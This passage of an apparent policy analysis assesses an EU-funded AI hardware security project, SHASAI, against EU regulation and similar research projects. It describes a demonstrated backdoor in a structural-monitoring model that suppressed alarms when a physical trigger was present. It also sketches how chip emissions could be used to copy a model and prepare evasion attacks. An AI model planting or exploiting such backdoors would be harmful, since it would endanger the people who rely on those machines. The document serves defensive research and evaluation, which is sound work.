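Companies and member states complained that the high-risk rules were due before the standards were ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Makers of AI-enabled machines also faced the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation at the same time, and with the CRA, a single cutting machine would have been subject to three laws.

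The CRA already lets the maker of a high-risk AI system include its cybersecurity risks in an assessment required by another law. The maker can also draw up one set of technical documents and one declaration of conformity for several laws, so the complaint about paperwork is only partly convincing. The lack of standards was a more serious problem, especially for a small company that can't afford lawyers and test laboratories to work out what "appropriate" means.

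Opponents of the delay replied that AI systems would spread before the promised protections applied. The EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about the delay in a joint opinion of January 2026. The exemption for existing designs strengthens the opponents' argument, because a model first sold just before the deadline may stay on the market for years. Attackers' tools also keep improving during the delay.

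Missing standards are a good reason to postpone formal assessments, but a weaker reason to postpone the basic duty to secure a system. The EU could have kept the original date for that duty and delayed only the detailed proof of compliance. The CRA fills part of the gap from December 2027, but not for medical devices or type-approved vans.

### Who is responsible when a manufacturer uses SHASAI's tools

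SHASAI's tools could supply much of the evidence that a manufacturer needs. The CRA requires technical documents that include a risk assessment, test reports and, if an authority needs it, the bill of materials. The partners plan tools for risk assessment, testing and analysing dependencies. Attestation could help show that a machine protects its programs against manipulation, and monitoring could provide the required security records.

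None of this makes a product compliant by itself. A manufacturer that draws up a declaration of conformity takes responsibility for the whole product, including components it bought. A clean report from a backdoor detector is evidence of care, but an authority may ask whether the detector works on gaze models, how often it misses a backdoor, and whether the manufacturer tested the version it sold. The partners can help by publishing error rates and known limits with the tools.

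They may also have legal duties. Under the AI Act, a company that supplies a tool or component for a high-risk AI system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. Tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so a provider that uses them saves money but can't demand the same support.

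Better testing can make compliance harder at first, because the CRA doesn't allow a product to go on sale with a known exploitable vulnerability. Once SHASAI's platform shows a manufacturer that attackers could exploit a flaw in practice, the manufacturer must deal with it before the product can go on sale.

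## What SHASAI and earlier EU projects have produced so far

A search in early December 2026, 13 months after SHASAI began, found no tool, dataset, test report or paper credited to its grant, and CORDIS still lists only the original plan. Researchers at Radboud University published new work this year on extracting weights from Nvidia chips, but they had started on that problem well before SHASAI existed.

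It is normal for a project to have no reported results at this stage. Sec4AI4Sec's first report on CORDIS covers its first 15 months. On the same schedule, SHASAI's first report would cover the period up to the end of January 2027 and appear after that.

### Seven comparable projects

Earlier and parallel EU projects give a better idea of what this kind of funding produces. The dates and budgets in the table come from the University of Cagliari's *Sec4AI4Sec Project*, FrontEndART's *AI4CYBER (Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity Reinforcement and System Resilience)*, Irish Tech News (for cPAID), and the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS (for SECASSURED). A dash means a search found no figure.

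| Project | Call | Aim | Dates | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4CYBER | 2021 | AI tools that find flaws, detect attacks and coordinate the response | September 2022 to August 2025 | – |
| KINAITICS | 2021 | Defences against AI-related attacks that reach the physical world | Ended September 2025 | – |
| Sec4AI4Sec | 2022 | Secure development and testing of software that contains AI | October 2023 to September 2026 | EUR 4.28 million |
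| CoEvolution | 2023 | Risk assessment of AI models through bills of materials | Active in 2026 | – |
| cPAID | 2023 | Protection of AI systems from data collection to operation | Three years from 2024 | – |
| GuardAI | 2023 | Robust AI on small devices, for example in drones | Active in 2026 | – |
| SECASSURED | 2024 | Continuous security checks with digital twins (simulated copies of a system) | Three years | EUR 6 million |

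### What the older projects delivered

AI4CYBER finished with 11 software components, according to CORDIS's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity Reinforcement and System Resilience*. One, AI4FIX, proposes repairs for vulnerable Java code and tests them automatically. It is the only component the final report describes as fully open source. Another, AI4DECEIVE, sets up decoy computers to keep intruders busy. A third launches simulated attacks on AI models to check their security, much as SHASAI's testing platform is meant to do.

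The 13 partners, including a bank, an electricity company and a hospital, planned to validate the tools in those three sectors. The final report states that the project achieved all its technical objectives, but gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or other trial figure. An outside bank couldn't tell from the report whether the new intrusion detector is better than its current one.

According to the report, AI4CYBER's partners added large language models to several components, though this was not in the original plan. This suggests that an EU project can change its methods along the way, which is encouraging for SHASAI because its partners also wrote their plan before some important advances, such as AI-written proofs about software.

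KINAITICS came from the same 2021 topic as AI4CYBER. Its partners built a program that learned in simulations how to respond to attacks. In the project's final report, CORDIS's *Cyber-kinetic attacks using Artificial Intelligence*, they put detection at up to 60 per cent faster and mitigation at up to 70 per cent faster. These are best-case figures, and the partners don't specify in the report what they compared the program with.

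Their phishing filter reached an F1 score of about 90 per cent. F1 combines the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. As with backdoor detectors, the second share falls when attacks are rare, and the report doesn't give the proportion of phishing in the test data.

The most relevant result for SHASAI is a physical backdoor that the KINAITICS partners publicly demonstrated in September 2025. They poisoned a model that monitors a structure for damage so that it suppressed its alarms when a physical trigger was present. After they retrained the model, it detected the defects correctly again. The demonstration shows that a backdoor can work through real sensors, which matters for all three of SHASAI's machines. The recovery is weaker evidence that retraining would work in practice, because the partners had planted the backdoor themselves and presumably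 knew what to train against, while a manufacturer with a suspicious model from a public hub usually doesn't.

KINAITICS reports 17 "Key Exploitable Results", but these include training and events as well as software, so the total is a poor measure of how many usable tools the project produced.

Sec4AI4Sec ended in September 2026, but the available results date from before then. By December 2024, nearly halfway through the project, it had published several datasets and an open-source benchmark for the security of machine-learning models. It had also drafted a framework for assuring the security of AI-based systems, but was still designing its trials. In March 2026, CORDIS listed 13 papers and eight public deliverables, which are the reports and other products that a consortium must submit to the EU.

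Judging by their titles, only three of the 13 papers are about the security of AI itself. Most of the others deal with ordinary software flaws and how to find or repair them. One of the three, by Mura and colleagues, presents a way to choose an attack's settings automatically. This would help SHASAI's testing platform, because a badly tuned attack makes a model seem safer than it is.

None of these reports mentions an organisation outside the consortium that uses the tools. CORDIS's *Artificial intelligence meets cybersecurity* lists Airbus, SAP and Thales among Sec4AI4Sec's partners, so the project's tools could plausibly come into wider use. Its datasets may also remain available after the project ends. Software Heritage, an archive of source code, plans to publish and maintain open data on vulnerabilities in open-source projects, according to its *Sec4AI4Sec* (2025).

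### Newer projects and their overlap with SHASAI

The three projects from the 2023 topic on robust AI are closer to SHASAI in subject. CORDIS listed 23 publications and six deliverables for CoEvolution in August 2026, and six publications for GuardAI in June. These counts are only a rough guide. GuardAI's list, for instance, gives the same title to two papers with different authors, which looks like a data-entry error.

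Some of the work could save SHASAI's partners time. One GuardAI paper presents a framework for simulating attacks on autonomous vehicles, close to what they need for the delivery vehicle. A cPAID paper by Shaikh and Amro, listed in CORDIS's *Cloud-based Platform-agnostic Adversarial aI Defence framework*, tests an object detector against printed-style patches from an attacker who can't see inside the model. *Open Access*, from KIOS CoE, a research centre in Cyprus that takes part in GuardAI, offers datasets and code for reuse, though at least one dataset of aerial pictures comes from earlier projects.

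Outsiders will find it harder to learn how well GuardAI's tools work together. A list of deliverables from KIOS CoE marks the reports on benchmarking and validation as sensitive, so the public won't see them. The partners will publish some algorithms and a program that recommends defences, but a manufacturer choosing between defences would most want the test results.

SECASSURED, which the EU selected together with SHASAI, overlaps with it the most, and small manufacturers may not know which of the two projects to follow. It will offer virtual environments for automated security assessments and help developers integrate software, hardware and AI components, according to CORDIS's *Building trust into complex systems*. Tecnalia's *Delivering AI-based digital assurance* (2026) reports that SECASSURED has 19 partners from ten countries. *Powering European Cyber Resilience*, by project partner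 ASSIST Software, describes 12 planned AI-powered services, from legal compliance checks to the continuous search for vulnerabilities.

SHASAI's hardware work sets it apart. According to FFG, the 2021 call had separate topics for secure hardware in connected devices, with five projects, and for AI in cybersecurity, with three. SHASAI combines the two subjects. Of the eight projects compared here, it seems to be the only one that promises to harden chips, check pretrained models for backdoors, and test its methods on cutting machines, devices that speak for their users, and vehicles.

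The combination would allow experiments that a project on only one of these subjects would probably leave out. For example, the partners could record a chip's emissions, build an imperfect copy of its model from them, and use the copy to prepare an evasion attack on the original. They could then measure how many recordings an attacker needs for the attack to work. That number may be far lower than a good copy requires, and the delivery vehicle's maker could use it to judge how much protection the chip needs. If SHASAI's hardware and AI teams publish separately and never run such a test, the project will have lost much of its advantage over the others.

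### Whether the EU spreads the money too thinly

FFG's list contains 55 cybersecurity projects from the Horizon Europe calls of 2021 to 2024. Each has its own consortium, management and publicity. Two of Sec4AI4Sec's eight public deliverables are about communication, and one of CoEvolution's six is a project manual. The EU also funds cybersecurity through the Digital Europe programme, whose 2024 call supported seven projects on CRA compliance alone.

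One objection is that many small consortia build similar prototypes that nobody maintains once the funding ends. The public record of the older projects gives this some support, since it shows many components and no outside users. Projects Magazine's *Manufacturing Transformed 2026* (2026) says in its foreword that industrial adoption rarely follows automatically. The publisher sells communication services to research projects, so it has an interest in saying this, but its explanation is reasonable. Factories need time to validate and integrate a new technology, and the funding may run out before they are ready.

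Several small projects can still be a sensible way to spread risk when nobody knows which method will work. Suppose each consortium has a 20 per cent chance of producing a good backdoor detector. With three consortia whose chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

But if all three try the same method, they are likely to fail together, and the EU will have paid for three projects to get little more than one attempt. One larger project might also have more than a 20 per cent chance of success, because it could afford more test models and measuring equipment.

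Some of the same people and companies also work on several of the projects. Battista Biggio leads Cagliari's work in Sec4AI4Sec and is an author of seven of CoEvolution's 23 publications. Aris Lalos is an author of five of CoEvolution's publications and four of GuardAI's six. FrontEndART received EUR 215,000 for its part in AI4CYBER, which developed automatic code repair, and then joined Sec4AI4Sec, which works on the same problem. Knowledge evidently passes from one consortium to the next, even if the software doesn't. But this overlap makes it harder to see why the projects need separate administrations.

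Some benefits also don't show up in a count of users. A company can build what it learned into its own product without announcing it. KINAITICS ran professional courses and hackathons, and it contributed to IDMEFv2, a standard format for reporting security events. KIOS CoE organised a joint event with Cyprus's national standards body, a partner in GuardAI. Work on standards may be the most lasting benefit. Manufacturers still lack an agreed way to show that a model is secure enough for the AI Act, and a sound test method in a European standard would reach far more of them than most prototypes would.

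On balance, there are good reasons to have several projects but only weak ones for so much duplication. CORDIS doesn't record how many outsiders use a project's tools a few years after it ends, so neither side has the most important figure.

The EU is funding more projects on the subject. In March 2026, the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (2026) published a call with EUR 20 million for a topic with the same title as SHASAI's. At EUR 4–5 million each, that would pay for four or five projects, compared with six in 2024. Applications closed on 15 September, and the winners will probably start in 2027, while SHASAI is still running. They would add more by testing and extending SHASAI's tools than by building their own versions.

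### How an outsider could judge SHASAI in 2029

A good first check of SHASAI's success is whether someone outside the consortium can obtain the tools, run them on their own model and get the results that the partners published. The number of papers and deliverables will be much weaker evidence. The partners' companies may reasonably want to sell some of the tools, but they can still offer a trial version. It also matters whether anyone is still maintaining the software in 2030, after the grant has ended.

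The partners should publish error rates that are precise enough to act on. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a backdoor detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, they would have to run it on about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. The US programme TrojAI trained more than 19,000 models, so such a test is possible, but a European project of this size may need to borrow models from others. For a hardened chip, the partners should report how many recordings an attacker needs with and without the protection, and how much the protection slows the model down.

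Independent re-tests would be more convincing than the partners' own tests, because many published defences have failed once somebody adapted an attack to them. Outside researchers would need the partners' test models and data, with enough detail to design new attacks. The partners have good reason to withhold instructions for attacking a machine in use, but they could still publish the attacks' success rates and release the details once the manufacturer has fixed the flaw.

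For each demonstrator, outsiders should look for a comparison of the same machine with and without SHASAI's tools. Ideally, people who didn't build the defences would carry out the attacks. The results should also cover normal use, including how often the eye tracker interrupted its user for no reason.

The strongest sign of success would be a manufacturer that was never a partner using one of the tools on a product it sells, without EU money for the purpose. April 2029 is probably too early to expect many such cases, since a maker of cutting machines may take years to adopt a new method, so 2031 would be a fair time to look again. Even two or three would be more outside use than the final reports of AI4CYBER and KINAITICS document.
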